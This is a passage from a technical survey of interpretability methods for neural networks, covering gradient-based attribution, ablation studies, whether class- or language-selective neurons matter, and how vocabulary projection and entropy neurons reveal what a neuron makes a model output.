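3. Multiply each neuron's coefficient by the difference between its two activations.

The forward pass stays the same, so the model's outputs don't change. The rules are:

| Operation | What it computes | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
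| Linear layer | A weighted sum | Use the ordinary gradient, or a variant that reduces noise |
| Normalization | A vector divided by its size | Treat the size as a constant |
| Activation function, such as SiLU | u · s(u), where s(u) lies between 0 and 1 | Treat s(u) as a constant |
| Attention | A weighted average of vectors from several tokens | Treat the weights as constants |
| Gate | The product of two numbers, u · v | Use the ordinary gradient, divided by 2 |

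When a model normalizes a vector, holding the length constant can make the gradient estimate more accurate. Suppose a vector has the coordinates 3 and 1, and the model divides it by its length, √10. The first coordinate becomes 0.949. If we set it to zero before the division, the result is 0, so its true effect is 0.949. But increasing the first coordinate also increases the length, which cancels most of the increase, so the ordinary gradient is only 0.032. Multiplying by 3 gives an estimate of 0.095. With the length held constant, the gradient is 1/√10 = 0.316, and the estimate is 0.949.

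The rule for activation functions works in the same way. SiLU, a smooth variant of ReLU used in many gated neurons, reaches its minimum of −0.278 when its input is about −1.28. The curve is flat there, so the ordinary gradient is 0. Treating s(u) = 0.218 as a constant gives −1.28 · 0.218 = −0.278, which is exactly the difference between the function's value at this input and its value at 0.

The gate needs a different correction because multiplying activations by their ordinary gradients counts the gate's output twice. If the gate multiplies u = 3 by v = 2, its output is 6. The gradient is 2 with respect to u and 3 with respect to v, so activation times gradient gives 3 · 2 + 2 · 3 = 12. Halving the gradients brings the total back to 6. Arora and colleagues show that without this rule, a path's score would double each time the path passed through a gated MLP block.

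RelP is still an approximation. It treats attention weights as constants, so it leaves out any effect a neuron has by changing which tokens later layers attend to. It also gives the wrong answer in the ReLU(h − 1) example, since the slope of that ReLU is 1 under either rule.

Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with actual patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the recipient-naming task that Li and Janson also used. The second prompt in each pair swapped the two names. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with actual patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better in the seven other models, which had up to 7 billion parameters. Its advantage was smaller for attention outputs. These figures are for whole blocks at each token, because Jafari and colleagues summed the scores of all the coordinates. Errors for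 single neurons could be larger.

The advantage isn't universal either. On the MIB benchmark, Arora and colleagues used each method to choose connections between attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1 8B, then measured how closely those connections reproduced the model's behaviour. The average error over five tasks was 0.08 for both RelP and attribution patching, 0.10 for IG-inputs, and 0.74 for randomly chosen connections.

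### Finding 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues also applied RelP to single MLP neurons in the experiment on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should continue it with "have" rather than "has". A second version of each prompt changes the subject's grammatical number, as in "The secretary near the cars". The output measure is the margin between the two verb forms.

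For each of four sentence types, they averaged the neurons' scores over 300 pairs of prompts and selected the neurons with the highest scores. They then tested the selection on 40 new pairs, using mean ablation in the original model. If m is the average margin, two statistics describe the result:

- faithfulness = (m with only the selected neurons intact − m with all neurons ablated) / (m of the full model − m with all neurons ablated)
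- completeness = (m with only the selected neurons ablated − m with all neurons ablated) / (m of the full model − m with all neurons ablated)

A perfect selection has a faithfulness of 1, because the selected neurons alone preserve the whole margin, and a completeness of 0, because ablating them removes it. Suppose the margin is 4 in the full model and 0 with every neuron ablated. If it is 3.6 with only the selected neurons intact and 0.4 with only the selected neurons ablated, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

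The roughly 200 neurons chosen with RelP gave nearly perfect values of both. They are a tiny fraction of the candidates, since the model has about 459,000 MLP neurons and the experiment counts each neuron separately at each token. RelP also needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients, and one backward pass instead of ten. It kept this advantage when Arora and colleagues selected neurons by comparing each activation with zero instead of with its value on the second version of the prompt.

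This is strong evidence because the gradients were used only to choose the neurons, while the reported values come from interventions, so errors in individual scores don't undermine it. However, the attention blocks remained intact throughout, so the 200 neurons don't perform the task alone. The result also may not hold for sentences that don't fit the four templates.

In a second experiment, the model had to answer questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron in layer 23 had a high gradient-based score. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 such questions, and in most cases they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state by changing this neuron alone.

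### When estimates and interventions disagree

Gradient scores can also point to the wrong part of the network. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) studied how Qwen2-7B solves arithmetic problems with numbers below 300. It ranked coordinates of the MLP blocks' output, after the output projection, rather than MLP neurons. One ranking used integrated gradients, and the other used the number of answers that changed when a coordinate was replaced with its mean.

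The top 50 coordinates in the two lists came mostly from opposite ends of the model. In the gradient list, 37 were in layer 27, the last layer, and none were in layers 3 or 4. In the ablation list, 42 were in layers 3 and 4, and only four were in the last two layers. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that the gradient method favours components close to the output, which act on the logits directly, while ablation reveals the components the model depends on to reach the right answer.

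Approximation error probably explains only part of the difference between the two lists, because the two methods also measured different things. The gradient scores compared activations on two groups of problems, while the ablations replaced activations with a mean. The ablations were also applied only while the model was writing its answer, and their effect was measured by counting changed answers, which gradients can't capture. Still, anyone using only the gradient list would have missed nearly all the coordinates with the largest measured effects.

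Sovrano and colleagues used gradients only to make a long list of candidate coordinates. To avoid ablating each one separately, they ablated a large group at once, discarded the group if the effect was small, and otherwise split it in two and repeated the test on each half. Where they could compare this search with ablating every candidate separately, it took about 2% as many ablations. It found 129 of the 133 coordinates whose ablation changed at least half of the outcomes, but only 791 of the 1,198 whose ablation changed at least a fifth. The search was much worse at finding coordinates whose ablation corrected a wrong answer. In Qwen2-7B, it found 11 of 168, because ablating a whole group can hide the benefit of ablating one member.

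Gradient estimates can also vary more between inputs than the effects they approximate. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) patched each connection between components of GPT-2 small on each input and compared the exact effects with gradient estimates from attribution patching. The standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often about half its mean, so its importance does depend on the input. For the gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, partly because the estimates were smaller on average.

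Averaging over more inputs reduces random errors of this kind, but it doesn't correct the error caused by saturation. If an output has levelled off on every input, every estimate is too low, and so is their average.

### The smallest change that alters the answer

One can also measure a neuron's influence by choosing an effect and finding how much the neuron must change to produce it. *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (Suri and Evans, 2020) defines a neuron's sensitivity on an input as the smallest change to its activation that makes the network give a different answer, so a low value means the neuron is sensitive.

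For neurons that feed directly into the logits, there is a simple formula. Let y be the network's current answer and z an alternative, and let w_y and w_z be the neuron's weights to their logits. The two logits become equal when the activation changes by

Δ = (logit of y − logit of z) / (w_z − w_y)

If the margin is 2, w_y is 0.5 and w_z is −0.3, then Δ is 2/(−0.8) = −2.5, so the answer changes once the activation falls by more than 2.5. If there are several alternatives, the Δ to use is the one closest to zero. Earlier layers have no such formula, so finding the smallest change requires a search.

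In the example network with c = 1, S has to fall from 4 to below 3 to change the answer. This requires h₃ to fall by more than 0.5, or h₁ or h₂ by more than 1, while no change to h₄ is enough. By this measure h₃ is the most sensitive neuron, although its activation never changes. h₁ would need a negative activation, which a ReLU neuron can't produce. A small Δ therefore shows that the answer would change if the activation changed by that much, not that any input could cause that change. Suri and Evans had the same problem with neurons that hardly varied across their data, because no input was likely to change their activations by Δ.

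They tested the measure on image classifiers. Removing the 20% most sensitive neurons lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points, while removing nearly half of the neurons, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference. They also looked for barely visible changes to an image that would push a single neuron past its critical value. In a standard classifier of small photographs, targeting only the most sensitive neuron changed the answer for 34% of images. When they tried 16 neurons one after another, at least one attempt changed the answer for 99.9% of images, as many as with a standard attack on the whole network.

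### Flattening a neuron's weights

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir, 2026) alters a neuron's output vector instead of its activation. It replaces the size of each weight with the average size and keeps the signs. For example, the vector (3, −1, 0.5, −0.5) becomes (1.25, −1.25, 1.25, −1.25). The neuron stays active and the sizes still add up to 5, but they no longer differ. The empirical margin sensitivity, or EMS, is the average amount by which this change reduces the margin between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one.

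EMS measures how much the margin depends on the detailed pattern of the output weights, not the neuron's total effect. A neuron with a single outgoing weight, such as h₁, would have an EMS of 0 however large its effect, because flattening leaves a single weight unchanged. Flattening is also a fairly mild change. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the flattened vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original.

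Shreyas and colleagues used gradients to make the search practical, since one of their models, with 4.5 billion parameters, has 663,552 neurons. They multiplied the gradient of the margin with respect to each output vector by the change that flattening would make, and kept the 256 neurons with the largest estimates in each layer. They then flattened these one at a time and measured the margin directly. The final scores therefore contain no approximation error, but the search misses any neuron that the gradient estimate wrongly ruled out.

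In six models trained for medicine, this procedure selected 38 to 66 neurons with a positive EMS on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Replacing the activations of all the selected neurons with their means lowered accuracy on MedQA by 6 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Shreyas and colleagues didn't repeat this test with random neurons, so it is unclear how much of the drop depends on which neurons were replaced.

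In two of the models, flattening these neurons raised the average margin on another set of questions, PubMedQA, which suggests that their tuning interferes with answering them. But mean ablation of the same neurons lowered accuracy on PubMedQA by 0.4 points in one model and 3.3 in the other. Flattening and mean ablation are different alterations, and Shreyas and colleagues had calculated EMS only from questions the models already answered correctly, where a higher margin can't add correct answers.

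## Whether selective neurons are the ones that matter

Measuring causal effects takes many runs of a network, and gradient estimates of them can be badly wrong. Selectivity can be measured from recorded activations alone, so if the most selective neurons also had the largest effects, measuring selectivity instead would save a lot of work. Experiments on this question have given apparently conflicting answers, largely because they removed different groups of neurons and measured different kinds of harm.

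### The inference from selectivity to importance

The usual reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The neuron's activation tells classes of input apart.
2. Later layers use this information to produce the output.
3. Therefore, removing the neuron would harm the output.

A selectivity statistic supports only the first premise. In the four-neuron network, h₄ separates the two classes perfectly, but its outgoing weight is 0, so the second premise is false. The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true. For example, the output depends on h₁, but setting h₁ to zero changes no answers because h₂ serves the same function. A neuron can also matter without being selective. Neuron h₃ has the same activation on every input, but setting it to zero flips half of the answers.

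Across these four neurons, the selectivity index (1, 1, 0, 1) has a correlation of −1 with the flip rate under zero ablation (0, 0, 1/2, 0). If we resample the activations instead, the flip rates are 1/4, 1/4, 0 and 0, and the correlation is +0.58. Changing only the replacement value can therefore reverse whether selective neurons seem to matter more or less than others.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complain that researchers often assume that a property of a single neuron matters to the network's behaviour. They partly blame pictures of what activates a neuron, which can create a strong feeling of understanding whether or not they represent the network faithfully.

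### Removing one neuron at a time

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a neuron's selectivity index predicts how much harm its removal does to the network as a whole. They used three image classifiers:

- a small network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset)
- an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10)
- a 50-layer convolutional network for photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet)

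They set one neuron or feature map at a time to zero and measured how this changed the loss on test images. They then computed the rank correlation between selectivity and the change in loss. This correlation is 1 if ranking the neurons by each measure gives the same order, and −1 if the orders are opposite.

In the digit network, the correlation was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted importance. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, removing selective feature maps did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

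In the CIFAR-10 network, the negative correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the harm done by removing it came mostly from the early layers. In the later layers, the two were unrelated. A likely reason is that early neurons detect simple features such as edges, which occur in pictures of every class. A good edge detector therefore has a low class selectivity index, even though much of the later computation may depend on it. Morcos and colleagues point out that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as edges, and that the two kinds of selectivity can behave differently. Amjad and colleagues cite an experiment by Ukita in which removing early feature maps that were highly selective for edge orientation did more harm than removing unselective ones.

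Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information. It was generally a poor predictor too, although the results were a little less consistent, with some relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

They concluded that highly selective neurons may even harm a network's performance, and that studying them to understand the network may be misleading. The correlations alone don't support the first claim, because they show only that removing selective neurons did less damage, not that it improved performance. Some of the important unselective neurons may also be like h₃, which matters under zero ablation but not under mean ablation.

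### Harm to a single class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a specialized neuron's effect. They removed single units from the networks AlexNet and ResNet18 and measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately.

One unit in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points, although removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

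When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the class drops. The losses for youth hostels and bedrooms therefore contribute only (23 + 15)/365 = 0.1 points to the overall figure. Averaging can also reverse the ranking of two neurons, as in this made-up example with 365 classes:

| Drop in accuracy, in points | Selective neuron | Unselective neuron |
|---|---|---|
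| Worst-affected class | 50 | 1 |
| Each of the other classes | 0 | 1 |
| Overall | 0.14 | 1 |

The unselective neuron matters about seven times as much for overall accuracy, while the selective one matters 50 times as much for one class. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their scene classifier. Removing a more selective unit tended to lower overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but it tended to lower accuracy more for the worst-affected class. Both results can hold because they measure different outputs.

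Selectivity also gives some indication of which class will be worst affected. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks to predict the worst-affected class from a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 scenes. On the units of two other networks, its predictions were correct 38% of the time. Random guessing would be correct 0.3% of the time, although always guessing the class that is most often the worst affected would do better.

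The largest of 365 drops in accuracy will look substantial even for a neuron with no systematic effect, because the network will misclassify a few more images of some class by chance. A comparison with random mixtures of units helps rule this out. Zhou and colleagues replaced the units with such mixtures, removed one mixture at a time, and found smaller drops for the worst-affected class. Single units therefore specialize in particular classes more than random mixtures do.

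How specialized units become depends on how the network is trained. Batch normalization and dropout, which switches off random units during training, both made the worst-class drops in accuracy smaller. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalization in their convolutional networks by default, which may have weakened any link between a unit's selectivity and the harm done by removing it.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units mattered for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some not at all.

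### Comparing neurons within a layer

Amjad and colleagues asked whether informative neurons matter when one removes many of them, and whether the answer changes when neurons are compared only within the same layer. They removed neurons cumulatively because their networks were so redundant that removing a single neuron often had no measurable effect. The networks were fully connected, meaning that each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. They trained 35 or 50 copies of each network from different random starting weights.

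One study first ranked the neurons in a digit classifier by their mutual information with the class, then set them to zero one after another, starting with the least informative. This did more harm than removing neurons in random order, and far more in networks trained with dropout. On this evidence, the uninformative neurons seem to be the important ones.

But mutual information tends to be higher in later layers, so the least informative neurons were nearly all in the first layer. Removing them deprived the second layer of its input. When Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons within each layer instead, the result reversed for networks with ReLU neurons. Removing the most informative neurons generally did more harm than removing random ones, and removing the least informative did less.

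This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Four invented neurons are enough to produce it:

| Neuron | Layer | Mutual information (bits) | Harm when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |

In each layer, the more informative neuron does more harm. Across all four, the rank correlation is −0.6.

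Amjad and colleagues believe this resolves the conflict with Morcos and colleagues' results, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also computed the correlation separately for each layer and found no relationship in the later layers of their convolutional networks. The type of network probably matters too, since Amjad and colleagues found much weaker relationships in networks with batch normalization and in networks with sigmoid neurons.

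Some of the positive results are also less impressive than they look. The third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network had 250 neurons, but only about 70 were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing the other 180 made almost no difference. A neuron that is never active has no information about the class and no effect when zeroed, so a ranking by information can do well here just by separating active neurons from inactive ones. In the fourth layer, 100 of the most informative neurons were enough for full accuracy, but about 250 had to be removed before the network lost its ability to classify, so many neurons in that layer were informative without being needed.

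Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, suggest that a neuron's selectivity predicts the harm from zeroing it only in combination with its average activation. In each layer of four image classifiers, they sorted the neurons into 16 equal groups by how much more active they were for a chosen class than for others and by their average activation. They then zeroed one group at a time and recorded how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

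Removing the group of units that was both most selective for the class and most active did the most damage in all four networks. In one layer of AlexNet, it lowered the correct class by nearly 300 places for pictures of bookcases. Removing selective groups with lower activity did much less damage, especially in AlexNet and VGG-16. Averaging over all selective units would mix large effects with small ones, which Hayne and colleagues suggest is one reason earlier studies found only weak relationships. Zero ablation may explain part of the pattern, since setting a unit's activity to zero is a larger change for a more active unit.

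Hayne and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recognize the class from each group's activations. The classifiers worked well for units that preferred the class and for units that preferred other classes, but removing the second group did not stop the network from recognizing the class. One would expect this from zero ablation, because a unit that is nearly inactive on pictures of bookcases hardly changes when it is set to zero, even if its inactivity helps to identify those pictures.

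### Training networks to be less selective

Removing a neuron from a finished network shows what that network depends on. It can't show whether the network had to develop selective neurons in the first place, since a network trained differently might have managed without them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α · (average selectivity index)

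Training reduces the loss, so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalizes it. The experiments left out the output layer, which has to be selective, and used 20 trained networks for each setting. The table shows the results of penalizing selectivity in three networks. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | Reduction in average selectivity index | Change in accuracy |
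|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of about 2.5 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of about 20 | about −2 points |
| Similar to VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 5 | −0.5 points |
| Similar to VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 10 | about −1 point |

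The networks can do well with far less selectivity than they normally develop, but rewarding them for developing more lowered accuracy in every network. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward significantly reduced accuracy, and a large one brought it down to about 25%.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty moved selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons. They looked for the combinations with the highest possible selectivity and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers.

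A low selectivity index doesn't mean that neurons contain little information about the class, since a higher baseline activation also lowers the index. Leavitt and Morcos checked their penalty with a second selectivity measure and found a similar reduction, so a shift in baseline alone is unlikely to explain the result. But the networks still classified images correctly, so the information must have been present in some form, even without neurons that strongly favour one class.

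Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why networks develop such neurons if they can do without them. They trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and measured selectivity after each one. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. In the early and middle layers, it fell over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level, while in the last group of layers it stayed high.

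In the early and middle layers of the trained network, removing the most selective feature maps did less harm than removing random ones, but in the last group of layers it did more. The selective maps in the early and middle layers mattered more during the first few epochs than they did later, though still less than random ones.

Ranadive and colleagues then penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers, much more strongly than the earlier study had found networks could tolerate. Accuracy suffered throughout training when they applied the penalty from the start, but the network did almost as well as without it when they waited one to five epochs. They conclude that selective neurons help the network start learning, and that those in the earlier layers of a finished network are mostly left over from early training.

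Timing clearly matters, but it is less clear why. A strong penalty in the first epoch may disrupt learning in ways that have little to do with a lack of selective neurons. Both penalizing and rewarding selectivity made the network predict a less varied set of classes in the first few epochs, which fits this possibility. When Ranadive and colleagues removed the penalty after a few epochs, the network slowly and partly recovered over the next 20 or more.

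### Languages and word senses

Similar disagreements have arisen over language models. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) compared two ways to find language-specific neurons in LLaMA-2 7B. The first, LAPE, selects neurons that are active mostly in one language. The second used layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind RelP, to estimate each neuron's contribution to the output, and selected neurons whose contributions in the target language were concentrated in a few inputs. Le and Li set the same number of neurons from each method to zero and gave the model a multiple-choice test in the target language.

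| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.347 | 0.372 |
| Selected by activation (LAPE) | 0.458 | 0.341 | 0.383 |
| Selected by relevance | 0.348 | 0.331 | 0.223 |
| Random | 0.425 | 0.317 | 0.360 |

Removing the neurons LAPE selected made almost no difference, and did less harm than removing random neurons in all three languages. Removing the neurons selected by relevance did far more harm in English and Vietnamese, but in Chinese it also did less harm than removing random neurons. The neurons selected by relevance were also not very specific to one language, since removing the Vietnamese set lowered the English score from 0.458 to 0.352.

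This seems to contradict Tang and colleagues, who found that zeroing LAPE's neurons for one language made a model worse at predicting text, mainly in that language. But predicting the next word of a Vietnamese text requires the model to produce Vietnamese, whereas a multiple-choice question only requires it to choose an option. LAPE's neurons may matter for producing a language but not for choosing an option.

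Selective neurons did matter more than others in a study of words with two meanings, such as "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, selected neurons whose average activation differed between the two meanings by more than two standard deviations. They replaced these neurons' activations with their means at the position of the ambiguous word, and did the same with equal numbers of random neurons and of neurons that responded equally to both meanings. In models with up to 345 million parameters, this changed the model's predictions 3 to 5 times as much for the selective neurons as for either of the other groups. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1.

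The harm was mostly limited to the preferred meaning. The table shows the results for 53 words in GPT-2, with 142 neurons in each group. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so an increase means worse predictions.

| Neurons replaced with their means | Change in perplexity, meaning A | Change in perplexity, meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
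| Equally active for both | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The effect for meaning B is convincing, but the effect for meaning A is no larger than the change from removing random neurons, which happened to improve the predictions.

Properties of a neuron's activations other than selectivity might also predict its importance. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) examined "Rosetta neurons", which have a matching neuron in another model. In Pythia-160M, 2,672 of the 36,864 MLP neurons have a match in GPT-2. Zeroing these harmed the model's predictions far more than zeroing the same number of other neurons from the same layers. A neuron that two separately trained models both develop may well do something useful, but this experiment doesn't show whether selective neurons in general matter more.

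### Concentrated influence and widespread information

The most direct way to compare information with influence is to rank the same neurons by both. In their study of how language models copy network addresses, Kadir and colleagues ranked neurons once by their mutual information with the type of prompt and once by the effect of zero-ablating them. The same neuron came first in both rankings in only one of the five models, Qwen3.5-4B.

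In three other models, the two top neurons differed but belonged to the same attention head, and in Qwen3.5-9B they belonged to different heads. Agreement on the head is weak evidence, because the rankings covered only a few heads, selected for their effect on the task. In Qwen3-8B they covered only one head, so they could not have differed on it. But comparing only the top neurons is a strict test, because when several neurons have nearly equal scores, small errors can change which comes first even if the rankings are otherwise similar.

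Kadir and colleagues also used the neuron with the largest causal effect in each model to detect prompts that asked for network information. On prompts like those used to find the neurons, its AUC was at least 0.97 in four of the five models. On network records from a different source, with trivia questions for comparison, the AUC was 0.87 in one model and between 0.29 and 0.54 in the other four. Detectors that used all the selected heads still had an AUC of at least 0.97. A neuron can separate two sets of prompts almost perfectly and fail on other prompts of the same kind, so even the first premise may hold only for the tested inputs.

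Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, found a sharper contrast in models that accept recorded speech. The models had to judge whether a speaker describing a picture was cognitively healthy or impaired. Five of the eight models did this well enough to study. For each class, Zhao and colleagues selected the 0.5% of MLP neurons with the largest difference in activation probability between recordings that the model classified correctly and confidently.

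In three of the five models, zeroing such a set moved the model's answers away from the corresponding class much more than zeroing random neurons from the same layers. The effect was largest in Kimi-Audio, where zeroing the "healthy" neurons changed the answer to "impaired" for 88% of the healthy speakers the model had classified correctly, compared with 16% for random neurons. Zeroing the sets with the strongest effects also shifted answers more than zeroing other neurons with similar levels of activity. Selecting neurons by activation alone therefore found influential ones in at least some models.

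Information about the diagnosis was much more widespread. Zhao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognize impairment from the selected neurons' activations and reached AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the models' own answers. But random sets of the same number of neurons did about as well. With only eight neurons, the selected sets averaged 0.12 higher in AUC, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it had mostly disappeared with a few hundred neurons.

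The first premise of the inference is therefore true of almost any large group of neurons in these models, but only a small group can change the answer. Even that group mostly affects how readily the model answers "impaired", rather than how well it tells speakers apart. For the four sets with the strongest effects, adding the same constant to the log-odds (the difference between the two answers' logits) of every recording reproduced 61% to 91% of the change, and the AUC of the model's answers fell by no more than 0.06. In this respect, the neurons resemble the constant neuron h₃, but mean ablation would be needed to show whether their effect also comes from a constant contribution.

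## What a neuron responds to and what it makes the model say

A neuron's incoming weights determine which inputs activate it, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the rest of the computation when it is active. The inputs and the effect can concern quite different things. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned feature in a language model that is active mainly on text about business and competition but makes words related to war more likely. Neither fact explains much alone, but together they suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

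Selectivity statistics describe only the incoming side, which is one reason they are such an unreliable guide to a neuron's effect.

### Projecting the outgoing weights onto the vocabulary

To see what an MLP neuron's output vector v does to the logits, one can multiply it by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

projection = W · v

The result has one number per token, which is how much one unit of activation adds to that token's logit if we ignore later layers and the final normalization. Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply the normalization to v first, then take the tokens with the highest and lowest numbers.

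Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and v is (2, −1). If the rows of W are (1, −1) for "war", (1, 1) for "trade" and (−1, 1) for "peace", the projections are 3, 1 and −3. An activation of 0.5 then adds 1.5 to the logit of "war" and subtracts 1.5 from the logit of "peace". An activation of −1, which a gated neuron can have, promotes "peace" instead. Only the differences between the tokens' logits affect the probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

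The projection takes one matrix multiplication and no data. In the four-neuron network, its counterpart is the list of output weights, 1, 1, 2 and 0. These weights distinguish h₄ from h₁, which no selectivity statistic can do. But they work so well only because all four neurons feed directly into the output.

### Direct and indirect effects

In a large model, later layers read what a neuron has added to the residual stream and respond to it. The neuron's effect on the output therefore has two parts:

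- The total effect is the change in the output when we alter the neuron and recompute everything downstream.
- The direct effect is the change when we alter the neuron but hold the outputs of all later blocks, and the scale of the final normalization, at their original values.
- The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

The direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. Suppose a neuron h has activation 1 and adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron k = 3h subtracts its activation from the same logit. The logit is then 1 − 3 = −2. If we set h to zero and hold k at 3, the logit falls to −3, so the direct effect is −1. If we also recompute k, the logit rises to 0, so the total effect is +2 and the indirect effect is +3. The projection of h onto this token is positive even though h lowers the token's logit overall.

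A projection reflects only the direct effect, so it should be more informative near the end of a model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions written from projections matched the features' measured effects poorly in early layers and better in later ones.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

A projection can mislead even in the last layer, because a neuron can also affect the output through the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by its size. If a neuron adds a long vector to the stream, the normalization shrinks everything else in it, even if the vector contributes nothing directly to any logit.

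Suppose the stream is (3, 4, 0) and the model divides it by its length, 5. The logits of two tokens are ten times the first and second coordinates of the result, so they are 6 and 8, and the second token has a probability of 0.88. If a neuron adds (0, 0, 12) to the stream before the division, the length rises to 13, the logits fall to 2.3 and 3.1, and the second token's probability falls to 0.68. The neuron's projection is 0 for both tokens and the second token is still more likely, but the model is much less confident.

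Real language models contain such neurons, called entropy neurons, which change how spread out the output probabilities are. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) searched the last layer of GPT-2 small for neurons whose output vector is long but has nearly the same projection onto every token's unembedding vector, and selected six. The unembedding matrix maps about a dozen directions in the model's 768-dimensional residual stream to almost zero, and the six neurons' output vectors lie almost entirely in those directions.

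To test the mechanism, they replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and recorded the average absolute change in the loss. They then repeated the measurement with the normalization scale frozen, which gives the direct effect, and computed

share of the effect through normalization = 1 − direct effect / total effect

The total and direct effects differed substantially for the entropy neurons but did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in several other models, including Gemma 2B and LLaMA-2 7B.

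Entropy neurons seem to work as a hedge. One of the strongest in GPT-2 small slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. Models become very confident when a passage repeats, so Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100-token passages, each repeated once. When they capped this neuron's activation at its average over the first copy, the entropy of the predictions on the second copy fell by up to 70%. A flip rate would not capture most of this effect, since entropy neurons rarely change which token the model ranks as most likely.

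Some neurons act on the logits directly and are still easy to misread. Token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One of them, in Pythia 410M, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This moves the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, not further away as one might expect, because the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur.

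### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, defined one score for what a feature responds to and another for what it makes the model say. Sparse autoencoders had learned these features from the residual stream of Gemma 2. The features are not neurons, but like a neuron, each has incoming weights and an output vector. Arad et al. projected the output vector onto the vocabulary and kept the top 20 tokens.

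For the input score, they took 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and noted the most activating token in each:

input score = share of these activating tokens that are among the top 20

For the output score, they amplified the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They looked for the token among the top 20 that the model now ranked highest as the next token. If this token has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, and probability p, then

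P = (1 − r/V) · p

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without it

Since V is very large, r/V is close to 0 for any token with a substantial probability. The output score is therefore roughly the increase in probability of a token that, according to the projection, the feature should promote.

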